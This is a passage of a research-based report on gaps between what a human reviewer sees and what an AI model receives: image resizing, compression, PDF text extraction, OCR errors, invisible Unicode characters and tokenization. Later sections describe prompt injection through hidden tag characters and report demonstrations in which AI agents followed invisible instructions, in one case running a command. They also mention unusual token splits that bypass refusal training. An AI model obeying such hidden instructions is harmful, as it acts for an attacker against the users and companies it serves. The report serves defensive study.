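To see how widely the problem applies, Cakiroglu and colleagues examined 20 configurations, each combining a released model's bicubic resizing with particular image sizes. They could construct certified pairs for 17 and ruled out their method for the other three. The 17 all shrink images by a whole number (2, 3, 4 or 6), while the other three shrink them by 1.5 or 2.5. Four of the 20 used non-default image sizes, so those results do not describe the default product. Even in the three excluded configurations, two different images could still become identical when the resized pixel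 values are rounded.

Choosing a different filter does not fully solve the problem. Quiring and colleagues recommend averaging as a protection against hidden pictures because it uses every pixel equally. But averaging allowed exact cancellation at every whole-number reduction that Cakiroglu and colleagues successfully reconstructed. A filter that makes it hard to hide content in the smaller image can therefore still make it easy to lose content from the larger one.

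Certified pairs are probably rare among ordinary files. None of the 200 benchmark images the researchers examined would shrink by a whole-number factor from its native size. After they resized the images so that this would happen, 48 produced certified pairs, and the added marks were clearly legible in only eight. The clerk's photograph shrinks by a factor of about 1.5 for newer Claude models and 2.6 for older ones, neither a whole number. Models that accept an image at its native resolution do not shrink it, so nothing cancels out, although some of them do shrink images above a pixel limit. The study does not estimate how many everyday errors have this cause, but it establishes that a person can see a fact in an image that no model could recover from its input. Ordinary blurring of small print is probably a more common problem, though it is harder to prove in any one case.

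### Lossy compression

JPEG compression makes a picture file smaller by discarding detail that people barely notice. It divides the image into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones less precisely. Most JPEG files also use chroma subsampling, which stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness.

Compression creates a divergence when the reviewer and the model have different copies, for example when the reviewer opens the original photograph and the model receives a copy that an app compressed on upload. If both work from the compressed file, the model may still interpret it less accurately than the reviewer, but that is a model error. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the two effects together in *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, testing nine open models on more than a million images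 compressed by 11 methods at four levels each.

Compression hurt text reading most. Averaged over the compression levels, JPEG lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by about 335 points out of 1,000 on a text-reading test and by 18 points out of 100 on SEEDBench, a general test of image understanding. The levels included far heavier compression than a typical upload undergoes. Understanding broke down mainly below 0.1 bits per pixel, compared with 24 bits per pixel in an uncompressed colour image.

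Newer methods that use generative AI to reconstruct a picture, by contrast, are good at keeping a scene recognizable at very small file sizes but bad at keeping its letters intact. One of them, StableCodec, lowered the same model's score by only 4.5 points on SEEDBench but by 662 on the text test. A reconstructed photograph of an invoice could therefore look convincing and have the wrong figures in it.

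Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the loss by training a small add-on that improved performance on compressed images by 10% to 30%. The add-on could not restore discarded information, so the models must have been failing to use some of what remained. Larger models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones.

Milder compression has less effect, at least on broad questions. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025), JPEG compression below a threshold set for each model did not change the answers of GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash on a general visual test. Heavy compression changed an average of 16% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers across 12 kinds of question. Those models are now old, so the figures are a better guide to which tasks are sensitive than to how current products perform.

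Tasks that depend on small visual differences appear to be more sensitive to compression. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) compared nine models at JPEG quality settings that people can hardly tell apart. The models' ranking shifted considerably on a test of which marked point is closer to the camera, but only one pair changed places on a general test. The depth test has only about 100 questions, so a change in two or three answers can reorder the models, and some of the shifts may be chance.

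Compression can mislead models about colours and edges. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026), a model used a tool to measure colours in optical illusions. Chroma subsampling had given slightly different values to regions that were originally the same colour, and the model sometimes concluded that the original colours differed. Compression also left grey fringes where two colours met, and the model reported these as boundary lines. A reviewer looking at the picture at normal size would probably not have noticed the colour differences or the fringes.

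### One file, two pictures

Resizing and compression produce a worse copy of one picture. Other files contain the material for two or more pictures, and the viewing software determines which one appears. The simplest example is an animation, of which Claude receives only the first frame, as described above.

Phones often save a photograph as the sensor captured it and add a metadata tag specifying how far viewing software should turn it. The clerk's viewer applies the tag and shows the delivery note upright. If the ingestion layer discards the metadata without first turning the image, the model receives the note on its side. No pixels are lost, but the bottom of the page is no longer at the bottom of the image, which matters if the task is to find the signature there.

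Transparency makes the picture depend on its background. PNG and several other formats can store an *alpha* value α for each pixel, from 0 for fully transparent to 1 for fully opaque. A viewer then calculates:

displayed colour = α × stored colour + (1 − α) × background colour

Black lettering on a transparent background is easy to read in a viewer with a white background, but it disappears if the ingestion layer places the image on black. Software that ignores the alpha values outputs the stored colours, including those of fully transparent pixels that no viewer would show. *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which automated systems processed these stored colours while people saw a different picture. Ordinary JPEG files are unaffected because they do not support transparency.

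JPEG files that hold high-dynamic-range (HDR) photographs have a similar problem. Android's Ultra HDR and Apple's Adaptive HDR formats store an ordinary picture together with a *gain map*, a second image that specifies how much to brighten or darken each pixel. ISO 21496-1, an international standard published in 2025, covers the gain map's metadata. Apart from some small corrections, the viewing software multiplies each stored value by 2^(*wg*), where *g* comes from the gain map and *w* is between 0 and 1. The value of *w* depends on how much brighter than normal white the screen can go at that moment.

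When *w* is 0, the viewer shows the ordinary picture, as software without gain map support always does. The picture a reviewer sees can therefore change with the screen, its brightness setting and the light in the room, while the model input stays the same. Normally both versions show the same scene and differ only in their highlights. Shen and colleagues showed that they can also be unrelated pictures, so a moderation service or an AI agent processes one while a person sees the other. Detecting this requires decoding both versions and comparing them, because each looks normal by itself.

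### Audio

The sampling theorem also applies to sound. A recording with 48,000 samples a second can represent frequencies up to 24,000 hertz, but if a service reduces it to 16,000 samples a second, the limit falls to 8,000. The software should filter out a tone at 10,000 hertz before the reduction, or it becomes a tone at 6,000 hertz that was not in the recording. What people hear and what machines detect can also differ before a file exists. Xiao and colleagues describe earlier work in which voice assistants responded to commands carried on ultrasound, which people cannot hear. The abstract of a conference talk on the Trail of Bits research, listed in Thinkst's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), names audio transformations as another possible route for prompt injection. A reviewer who listens to the original recording may therefore not hear what the model receives,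 and a transcript of the original will not reveal the difference.

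## PDF pages and the text extracted from them

A model given a photograph receives some version of the picture the reviewer saw, but it often receives a typed PDF page as text. Software extracts that text using information in the file that is separate from the information used to draw the page, and the two may not match.

### Why a page has two paths

In a PDF, the drawing commands for typed text consist largely of character codes and positions. To show the total on an invoice, a viewer looks up each code in the font, finds the outline of a digit and paints it in the right place. It can do this without identifying which digit the outline represents.

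An extractor needs the characters but not their outlines, and it gets the characters through the lookups described earlier, starting with the font's translation table, or *character map*. If part of a page has replacement text for accessibility, some extractors return that text instead of the characters in the drawing commands. The viewer uses neither the character map nor the replacement text to paint the page.

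This separation is useful because many PDFs include only the letter shapes they need, numbered in an arbitrary order, so a search for "invoice" might find nothing without a character map. Some typefaces draw "fi" as one joined shape, and the map lets a reader copy it as two letters. Replacement text lets screen-reading software speak an ornamental initial that the file stores only as a drawing. According to Liu and Ming, the PDF standard introduced the character map to support search and accessibility in fonts with unusual encodings, before anyone passed PDFs to language models.

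Other software relied on text extracted from PDFs before language models did. In *PDF Mirage*, Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) observed that people trust PDFs partly because common programs cannot edit them, even though a PDF's content can differ from its appearance. They demonstrated the problem in plagiarism detectors, search engines and systems that assign conference papers to reviewers. Markwood and colleagues noted that these services avoided OCR because of the computing it requires, so they worked from text that no reader had checked against the page.

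### Four families of mismatch

Liu and Ming sort their 25 kinds of mismatch into four families.

| Family | Kinds | The page shows | An extractor may return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 3 | R | A |
| Hidden text | 11 | LARK-27 | LARK-27XQ9 |
| Reading order | 3 | A B C D E F | A C E B D F |
| Font decoding | 8 | ABC | CAB |

In a *semantic override*, the file supplies the wrong characters for visible text. For example, the character map may identify the code that draws an R as an A. Wherever that code occurs, the page shows an R and the extracted text has an A. Replacement text can have the same effect on a whole phrase, as in the page described earlier that displays "SAFE" while some extractors return "FRAUD".

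*Hidden text* is text that the drawing commands contain but a person cannot see on the page. It may be white on a white background, lie beyond the edge of the page, sit underneath a picture or belong to a layer that is switched off. In the table's example, the page shows a short review code, and the file contains three more characters that the viewer does not show. Extractors cannot simply discard all invisible text, because the searchable text layer that a scanner adds to a page is also invisible.

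*Reading-order* mismatches arise because each drawing command has its own coordinates, so a program can write the commands in any order without changing the page. The example in the table is the two-column page described earlier, whose file stores the whole left column before the right one. That order would be correct for a two-column newspaper article, so the extractor has to identify the type of layout, and a table of labels and values is easy to mistake for two columns of prose.

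*Font-decoding* mismatches come from missing or incomplete font information. In the table's example, the font has no character map, and the names of its shapes do not match the letters the shapes draw. An extractor that falls back on the names returns the right letters in the wrong order. With other incomplete fonts, some extractors read the character codes in pairs and returned Chinese characters for a page of English. Viewers displayed all these pages normally because they still had the letter outlines.

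Only the hidden-text family adds words that a person cannot see. In the other three families, which account for 14 of the 25 kinds, all the page's text is visible, but the extractor returns something different. A hidden-text filter therefore has nothing to remove, and a reviewer who searches the page for faint or tiny print will find nothing suspicious.

Some of the same structures appear in harmless files. Liu and Ming examined 4,722 academic papers and found fonts without a reliable character map in 6.8% of them, mostly because of the typesetting software that researchers use for mathematics. Layouts with an ambiguous reading order appeared in 3.1%, hidden text in 0.11%, and overrides in 0.02%. They inspected 30 of the font cases by hand and found no sign of an attack, but an extractor still can't reliably identify the characters in such a file.

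### Tests on extraction programs

To find the mismatches, Liu and Ming started from a machine-readable model of the PDF standard. They used a language model to suggest places where two reasonable programs might behave differently, then built 532 groups of test files to test these suggestions. Open-source PDF programs produced different images or text for 154 groups, and different text for 72. Many of the 72 had the same underlying cause. After merging these and discarding the ones that did not display consistently, they had 25 kinds of mismatch, 14 of which they had not found in earlier work on PDFs and language models.

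They then made a one-page file for each kind of mismatch and ran each file through 16 PDF processing systems. Ten of these both display pages and extract text, so the researchers could compare the text each one extracted with the page it displayed. The other six only extract text for other software. Every kind of mismatch appeared in at least one system, and no system was free of them.

Among the ten display programs, Adobe Acrobat had the fewest mismatches (9 of 25) and PDFium, the PDF engine in Google Chrome, had the most (22). Acrobat's count is low partly because its text export failed on several of the font files, and the researchers did not count failures as mismatches. The text-only systems ranged from 10 mismatches for LlamaParse, a commercial product made for AI applications, to 20 for the open-source library PyPDF.

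Features meant to help users can make the extracted text differ from the visible page. Replacement text changed the output of five of the ten display programs but none of the six text-only systems, which appear to ignore it. An altered character map affected seven of the display programs and all six text-only systems. An extractor with better accessibility support can therefore be more vulnerable to mismatches caused by replacement text than a cruder extractor.

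These differences also limit what a reviewer can learn by copying text out of a viewer, because the viewer uses its own extractor. If the clerk uses Acrobat and the AI service uses PyPDF, the copied text may match the page even though the service's text does not.

### Tests on commercial services

In March 2026, Liu and Ming tested whether these mismatches change a model's answers. They used seven services that accept PDFs through an official API: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.2, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3, and the Chinese models Kimi K2.6, Qwen-Long and GLM-5.1. They wrote short documents in which the page and the extracted text contained different claims. The false claims were harmless and contained no instructions to the model.

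The researchers used two tasks. In the first, the model had to summarize a news article in two or three sentences, and the mismatch counted as successful if the summary repeated a claim that was absent from the page. In the second, the model had to give a short answer from the document, and the mismatch counted as successful if the model returned the extracted answer instead of the visible one. They needed both tasks because a false paragraph easily gets into a summary, but a reordered or garbled code may show up only when someone asks for that code.

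Some of the 25 kinds suited both tasks, which gave 36 combinations. For each combination, the researchers made a control document with the same visible page and prompt but without the mismatch. They ran every control five times on each of the seven services. None of these 1,260 runs produced the false claim or answer, so the models were not producing them by chance.

A service *exposed* a mismatch if at least one of ten identical requests produced the false content in either task. That threshold is low, but the results were usually consistent. In the summary task, 65 of the 69 exposed combinations of mismatch and service produced the false content in at least eight of the ten trials, as did 96 of the 100 in the question task. Ten trials are too few to estimate a precise rate, since even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of 72%.

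The table shows how many of the 25 mismatches each service exposed through its API and through its web chat product.

| Service | API | Web chat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen | 17 | 13 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |

The Qwen figures come from two models because Qwen-Long has no web chat, so the researchers used Qwen 3.5 for that test. Gemini's web chat exposed none of the one-page files, probably because it worked from images of the pages, but this protection did not hold for a 120-page file.

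Models with similar totals can have different weaknesses. GLM-5.1 exposed all 11 kinds of hidden text but only one of the eight font-decoding mismatches. Kimi K2.6 exposed only seven kinds of hidden text, but also all three overrides and many of the font and reading-order mismatches. A company that mostly receives scanned or typeset reports might care more about fonts and reading order than about hidden text, and it could not choose between services from the total alone.

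### The same model behind different software

Liu and Ming conclude that exposure depends mainly on the ingestion layer, not the model. They tested this by changing one while keeping the other the same, as far as an outsider can.

Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ widely in capability, but they exposed the same 15 mismatches. If the cause lay in the model's reasoning, the most capable of the three should have done better. GPT-5.4 exposed 21 mismatches through OpenAI's API but only 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Three of the four that disappeared involved text that was off the page, extremely small or flattened to zero height, so Azure's software probably removes text with impossible dimensions. Sonnet 4.6 also exposed 15 through Amazon Bedrock, so changing the host does not always change the number of mismatches.

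The most direct evidence comes from Ollama and LM Studio, two programs for running models on a personal computer. The researchers could inspect the text that each program placed in the model's context instead of inferring it from answers. That text contained the wrong content for 16 mismatches in Ollama and 17 in LM Studio. No model had processed the text at that point, so a model error cannot explain the result. These counts are not directly comparable with those for the commercial services, where the wrong content also had to appear in an answer.

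For the commercial services, this conclusion is inferred from behaviour, and the model may also play a part. According to Anthropic's documentation, described above, its service sends an image of each page along with the text. If that applied to these requests, Claude had the correct wording in the image and still repeated the wrong wording from the text. The ingestion layer introduced the error, but a model that compared the image with the text could have caught it. The scoring allowed for this by not counting an answer that only warned about hidden text as a success for the mismatch.

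A company needs more than a model's name to approve an AI system. A test of GPT-5.4 through the API does not show how the same model will process the same invoice in web chat or on Azure. The vendor can also change the ingestion layer without renaming the model.

Liu and Ming reported their findings to all seven vendors before submitting the paper, and described the coordination as ongoing. They later tested GPT-5.5, which exposed 18 mismatches, three fewer than GPT-5.4. It no longer passed on text that was off the page, close to zero in size or flattened to zero height, which are three of the four kinds of text that Azure removed. Overrides and font-decoding mismatches remained. OpenAI may have made the change for unrelated reasons. All these counts date from the first half of 2026, and newer models have since replaced most of those in the table.

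### Errors in reading the displayed page

OCR works from the displayed page, so an altered character map or a line of white text cannot affect it. But OCR makes its own errors, which also enter the model's input.

Traditional OCR programs identify characters mainly by their shapes. Many newer systems use a vision-language model, which generates the text of the page one token at a time. The model uses learned language patterns as well as the image, which helps when a letter is blurred but can also produce a plausible word or figure that is not on the page. As with the screenshot reader described earlier, such an error is a divergence when one model does the OCR and another works from the transcript.

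Errors in numbers are especially hard to notice. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) gives examples from clean pages. In one, a museum's conversion rate of 26% became 20%. In another, an extra zero turned a software timeout of 30,000 milliseconds into 300,000. Both results look like ordinary figures, so nothing in the transcript would prompt a reader to check the original.

Some systems also correct mistakes that are on the page. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, altered words in 1,455 one-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean and had 15 systems transcribe them. Some words had their inner letters scrambled, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". The letters were still legible, and the correct transcript kept the scrambled spelling.

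Traditional OCR restored none of the scrambled English words to their normal spelling. Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model, restored 27.4%, and olmOCR-2-7B, a model trained specifically for transcription, restored 58.6%. Gemini 3 Flash, also a general model, restored none, so a system that uses a language model can still transcribe faithfully. Changing about 5% of the characters also raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the untouched words to as much as 7.3 times its normal level.

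Silent correction is harmless or even welcome for many tasks, but it matters when the mistake is evidence. A misspelled company name on an invoice can be a sign of forgery, and a clerk could see it, but an agent that receives the corrected name cannot. Lee and colleagues mention legal documents, medical records and historical manuscripts as other cases that may need a literal copy. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, warns that relying on language patterns can become a liability when the page is hard to read.

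A vision-language model can also add whole passages. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a page for which Mistral OCR 4.1 produced a table of percentages that was not in the document. An older accuracy measure gave this output 98.6 out of 100, the same score as another system's output without the table, because both had recovered nearly all of the real text.

Their own measure is meant to prevent this. It calculates one score for how much of the page the system recovered and a separate cap that falls with each serious error, and the final score is the lower of the two:

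final score = min(content recovered, severity cap)

A change that could mislead a reader, such as a wrong value on a form, has to lower the score by at least ten points, however long the page is, while a harmless difference in format should not lower it at all. On this measure, the output with the invented table scored 58.7 and the other output scored 100.

Doulcet and colleagues tested 44 configurations on 4,317 pages. The best document parser averaged 90.1, and the best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 85.7. Scores varied most on charts, from 1.2 to 92.6, partly because several systems describe a chart in words without extracting its data. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, which sells the top-ranked parser, and they set the severity levels by their own judgement. Even so, their results indicate that the best systems of late 2026 still make errors on difficult pages.

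### From reading errors to wrong answers

The studies that follow measure how much such errors affect a model's answers. Most use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software splits documents into passages, searches for the ones relevant to a question and gives those to a model. An OCR error can prevent the search from finding the right passage, or leave the model with incorrect text when the search does find it.

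*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early measurement of how OCR errors affect a model's answers, using 8,498 questions about 8,561 pages. It scored answers by F1, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one. The average score was 36.1 with a carefully corrected transcript of the pages and 31.1 with the best OCR system, a loss of about 14%. All the systems in the study are now old, and scores were low even with the corrected text because the answering models were small and received only two passages per question.

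More recent work has found larger losses on difficult documents. In *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026) selected 570 documents from industry, most of them for troublesome features such as watermarks, very wide pages and tables that continue onto the next page. GPT-5 answered 89.8% of questions correctly when the system used accurate text and 73.5% when it used OCR output. Accuracy fell to 52.9% when GPT-5 received images of the retrieved pages instead of their text, though newer models are better at using text in images.

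The loss depended more on the kind of error than on the number of wrong characters. The table gives averages across the OCR systems for some of the document types.

| Document type | OCR accuracy | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Several fonts | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Watermarks | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Meaning carried by colour, underlining or strikethrough | 82.9% | 52.8% |
| Tables across pages | 40.7% | 63.8% |
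| Very wide pages | 28.1% | 49.1% |

A model can often work out words damaged by a watermark from their context, but when formatting is lost, the remaining text gives no clue to what it was. In one contract, someone had struck out a delivery period of 90 days and a penalty of $5,000 a day and replaced them with 60 days and $2,000. The OCR output contained every word correctly but not the lines through the old terms, so it read "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and "$5,000 $2,000 per day". The model given this text could not determine which terms applied and attributed the conflict to drafting errors in the contract, though a person could easily have told from the page.

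With one leading OCR system, answer accuracy on documents of this type fell by 41.2 points, but the share of the necessary evidence that the search found fell by only 10.6, so the search was not the main problem. It usually still found the right passage, but the extracted text had lost the information that the formatting conveyed. A quality check that counts wrong characters would have missed this loss in the contract.

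Damage to a page's structure can also matter more than its size suggests. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Document Parsers Break?*, added small marks to document pages and compared a model's answers to questions about the pages before and after. A thin mark across a line of text can make a parser skip the line and join the text above it to the text below, as if nothing were missing. With the parser MinerU, the model's answers exactly matched the correct ones for 63.5% of questions on clean pages. This fell to 56.2% when marks covering only about 0.1% of the page disrupted its structure, but only to 63.1% when an equally small area was erased elsewhere.

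A second parser lost 5.5 points from structural marks and 0.5 from the erasures, so the pattern was not unique to MinerU. The researchers placed the marks deliberately, so the study does not show how often a fold or pen stroke causes the same damage. It does suggest that a reviewer cannot judge the risk by how clean a page looks, because a barely noticeable line can remove a sentence from the model input while a large stain can leave the sentence intact.

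The choice of parser also affects agents that search documents. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test by the software company Databricks, has 133 questions about 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins spanning nearly a century. The researchers removed any text layer from the PDFs so that the agents could not rely on old OCR. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered an average of 34.1% of the questions correctly when they had the documents. Giving them a structured version of the pages, made by Databricks' own parser, raised their scores by an average of 16.1% in relative terms. Databricks has an interest in that result, but the questions and underlying documents stayed the same, so the gain came from changing the text the agents worked from.

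## Characters on screen, code points and tokens

A human reviewer and a model can receive different content even from a plain-text email, which has no page layout and no fonts with faulty character maps. One program turns the stored characters into visible shapes for the reviewer, another turns them into tokens for the model, and the two programs can treat the same character differently.

### Three layers

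Computers store text as a sequence of *code points*, the numbers that Unicode assigns to characters. The letter "c", for example, is U+0063, where 0063 is hexadecimal. A viewer draws the code points as shapes, which are normally all the reviewer sees. A tokenizer converts the same code points into the tokens that the model receives.

The same shapes can come from different code points. The table shows the word "café", an example from EmojiFYI's *Unicode Normalization Forms*, stored in each of the two ways of writing "é" described earlier. UTF-8, the usual format for saving text, uses one to four bytes per code point.

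| Layer | One-character "é" | "e" plus accent |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes on screen | café | café |
| Code points | U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+00E9 | U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+0065 U+0301 |
| Bytes in UTF-8 | 63 61 66 C3 A9 | 63 61 66 65 CC 81 |

Most current models use a tokenizer based on *byte-pair encoding*. The tokenizer splits a text into bytes, then joins neighbouring pieces using a fixed list of merge rules, which come from pairs that often occurred together in a sample of text (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, *Broken Tokens?*, 2025). One example is cl100k_base, which OpenAI published for its GPT-4 generation of models. In an example from AI Engineer, cl100k_base turns the nine-character string "2 + 2 = 4" into seven tokens.

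Each token in cl100k_base stands for a fixed run of bytes, and joining the runs gives back the original text. Different byte strings therefore cannot share a token sequence, so the two forms of "café" must produce different tokens. Some systems normalize the text first so that both forms produce the same tokens.

The difference is usually harmless, but it can cause mistakes when software compares text. Suppose the supplier's name begins with "Café", and the company's supplier list stores that word as four code points while the invoice stores it as five. A lookup tool that compares code points finds no match, and the agent reports an unknown supplier. The clerk sees two identical names and cannot tell from the screen what went wrong.

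### Look-alike and invisible characters

Some characters look almost the same but have different code points, and others are invisible. All the kinds in this table have legitimate uses, so software cannot simply reject all text that contains them.

| Kind | Legitimate use | What a reviewer may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters, such as Latin "a" (U+0061) and Cyrillic "а" (U+0430) | Writing in different alphabets | Which alphabet a letter comes from |
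| Zero-width joiners and non-joiners | Controlling how letters join in Indic scripts, combining emoji | That the text contains extra characters |
| Variation selectors | Choosing between versions of a character, such as a plain or coloured symbol | Extra characters after a visible one |
| Tag characters (U+E0000 to U+E007F) | The flags of England, Scotland and Wales | A run of characters that spells out words |
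| Direction controls | Mixing English with Arabic or Hebrew | The order in which the file stores the characters |

Look-alikes also occur in ordinary technical writing. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, gives the example of the small mu. It is both a Greek letter and the prefix for "micro", and Unicode has a code point for each use.

When characters look alike, the model may receive information that the reviewer lacks. If a fraudster's email address contains a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a", a clerk may think it matches the supplier's address, while the model receives different tokens for the two. The model could then detect the fraud, but it may not compare the addresses.

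Direction controls were a problem for human reviewers before people began using them against language models. Boucher and Anderson used them in *Trojan Source* (2023) to put invisible vulnerabilities into source code, as Graves (2026) notes in *Reverse CAPTCHA*. A reviewer reads the characters in the order displayed, but the compiler, which turns the code into a working program, processes them in the order stored. More recently, the GlassWorm malware used characters that code editors do not display, according to MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques.

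Tag characters are an especially clear case because they mirror the letters, digits and punctuation of basic English text. Unicode first intended them to label the language of a text and later reused them for flags. *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, a 2024 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, offers a file that appears to contain only a pair of square brackets. A script that lists the file's code points finds 12 tag characters between the brackets, spelling "Language Log".

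In Chrome on a Mac, the post's readers saw the file as two brackets with nothing between them, but in Chrome on Windows they saw a string of odd symbols. One reader explained that Windows had misidentified the character encoding and displayed each byte as a separate character. Because of this error, Windows users could see that the file contained something that the correct display hid.

Listing the code points is a simple way to find hidden characters, but someone still has to distinguish suspicious ones from harmless ones. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes how Microsoft searched emails for tag characters that might carry instructions to AI systems. A simple rule also caught the three flag emojis that contain tag characters. The Welsh flag, for example, consists of a flag symbol, five tag characters spelling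 "gbwls" and a sixth that ends the sequence. After Microsoft refined the rule, it mainly found ordinary phishing messages that used invisible characters to disguise words from email filters.

The length of a run of tag characters helps to separate flag emoji from hidden messages. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, a February 2026 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes a scanner that gives a high-severity warning for more than ten tag characters in a row. A single flag never has that many. Rehberger scanned two public collections of skills, which are files of instructions for AI agents, and found invisible characters that were mostly parts of emoji or test cases for other scanners.

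### Whether models follow invisible text

Graves asked five models 30 trivia questions, each containing a hidden instruction to give a different answer. Graves wrote the instruction in tag characters in some versions and in a code made of zero-width characters in others. Graves also varied whether the model could run Python and how much help the system prompt gave with decoding, from no hint to a full explanation. A reply counted as compliant only if it contained the hidden answer and not the visible one.

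The study covers 8,308 outputs, including controls without hidden text. The table gives each model's compliance rate over all the encodings and hint levels.

| Model | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

Python makes such a difference because a model can write a short program that converts the hidden code points into letters. These averages overstate the risk from an ordinary document, because three of the four hint levels told the model that hidden text was present. When the model got no hints, compliance was at most 1.1% without Python and between 0% and 11% with it. These lower figures apply to the clerk's agent, because someone who controls only the text of an invoice cannot add hints to the system prompt. The figures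 with hints measure what the models can decode when they know hidden text is there.

The results also depended on the encoding. With Python and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions in zero-width characters and almost none in tag characters, while Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tag characters. Graves suggests that the companies' tokenizers represent these characters differently. Or OpenAI's software may have removed the tag characters before they reached the model. Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* (2025) reports that OpenAI generally counters them in the model or its API. We cannot determine from compliance rates alone whether a model ignored the hidden text or never received it.

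Rehberger's demonstrations show that hidden instructions can work without any hints. In Windsurf, a programming tool with a built-in agent, a file that appeared empty made Claude Sonnet 3.7 call a web tool. The instructions were invisible in Windsurf's main editor but visible in a small preview pane. In the 2026 post, Rehberger added invisible instructions to a published skill file, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ran the command they contained while automatic command approval was on. Because a demonstration needs only one success, these results are little evidence of how often such instructions typically work. Skill files, unlike trivia questions, are also meant to contain instructions for the agent.

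The risk has changed as companies have updated their products. On an older public test, Trend Micro, a security company that sells a filter against such attacks, measured attack success rates from 3.1% for Mixtral 8x7B to 87.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Rehberger repeated the skill demonstration on February 10, 2026, Claude Code consistently detected the hidden characters and refused, but Anthropic's claude.ai website did not yet have the same protection for skills. A month earlier, the security company FireTail (2026) had tested a related method that hides text in emoji, which worked on Gemini and, at the second attempt, on Grok, but not on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Meta's assistant. These tests all predate the leading models of late 2026, whose rates may differ.

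Criminals have already tried the method on the kind of task the clerk performs. On October 22, 2026, the email security company Sublime Security observed a campaign of fake invoices for around $88,000, mostly addressed to financial controllers. According to *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026), readers saw an ordinary fraud attempt with a fabricated reply chain and a discount about to expire, but the emails also contained an instruction in tag characters, aimed at agents that summarize emails or act on them. The campaign is evidence that attackers expect some agents to obey such text, but it does not show that any did.

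### One string, many token sequences

A model can receive different tokens for two strings with identical code points. The vocabulary of the open model Qwen2.5 includes "The" as a single token, but also "T" and "he", which together decode to the same text, as Dong and Qin (2026) point out in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) reports that the number of possible splits generally grows exponentially with the length of a text.

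A tokenizer normally splits a given text the same way every time, and this split is called *canonical*. Someone who sends a model only text therefore cannot choose a different split. Other splits arise mainly when a model generates them or an operator changes the tokenization.

How text is split into tokens may not matter to a reviewer, because splitting a word differently does not change its meaning. Zheng and colleagues gave models randomly split versions of the questions in 20 benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. Even when nearly every letter was a separate token, the three models kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. These splits are far more unusual than any in normal use, so the choice of split rarely changes the outcome for capable models reading ordinary prose.

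Some losses were much larger than the averages, however. On one set of difficult science questions, random splits lowered OLMo-2's accuracy from 77.0% to 39.6%, but lowered Qwen's by only 1.8 points. Models that had not been trained to follow instructions did much worse, and replied to text split letter by letter with nonsense such as "haviin gauests at your hoome". Zheng and colleagues suggest that all the models treat the unusual splits as misspellings, but that those without instruction training imitate them. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that models handle unusual splits better in some languages than in others.

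Numbers are an exception, because even the canonical split can cause errors. Llama-3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0", whereas people group digits from the right. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, the model's accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. The characters were the same in both versions, so a person would have seen no difference. Newer models may be better at arithmetic, but the result shows that splits can affect how a model handles numbers like those on an invoice.

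Training that restricts a model's behaviour may also work less reliably on unusual token splits. Dong and Qin cite earlier research in which a model refused an unsafe request in its canonical form but answered the same request when it was split differently. *The Tokens Remember* reports that unusual splits can also bypass methods for editing or removing a model's knowledge. Someone who can send only text cannot exploit either weakness directly, but someone running the model on their own computer could.

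### Text that becomes a control token

The clearest exception involves *control tokens*, vocabulary entries reserved for marking structure, such as the chat template's markers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists examples that mark the start and end of a text and the start of a user's or assistant's turn.

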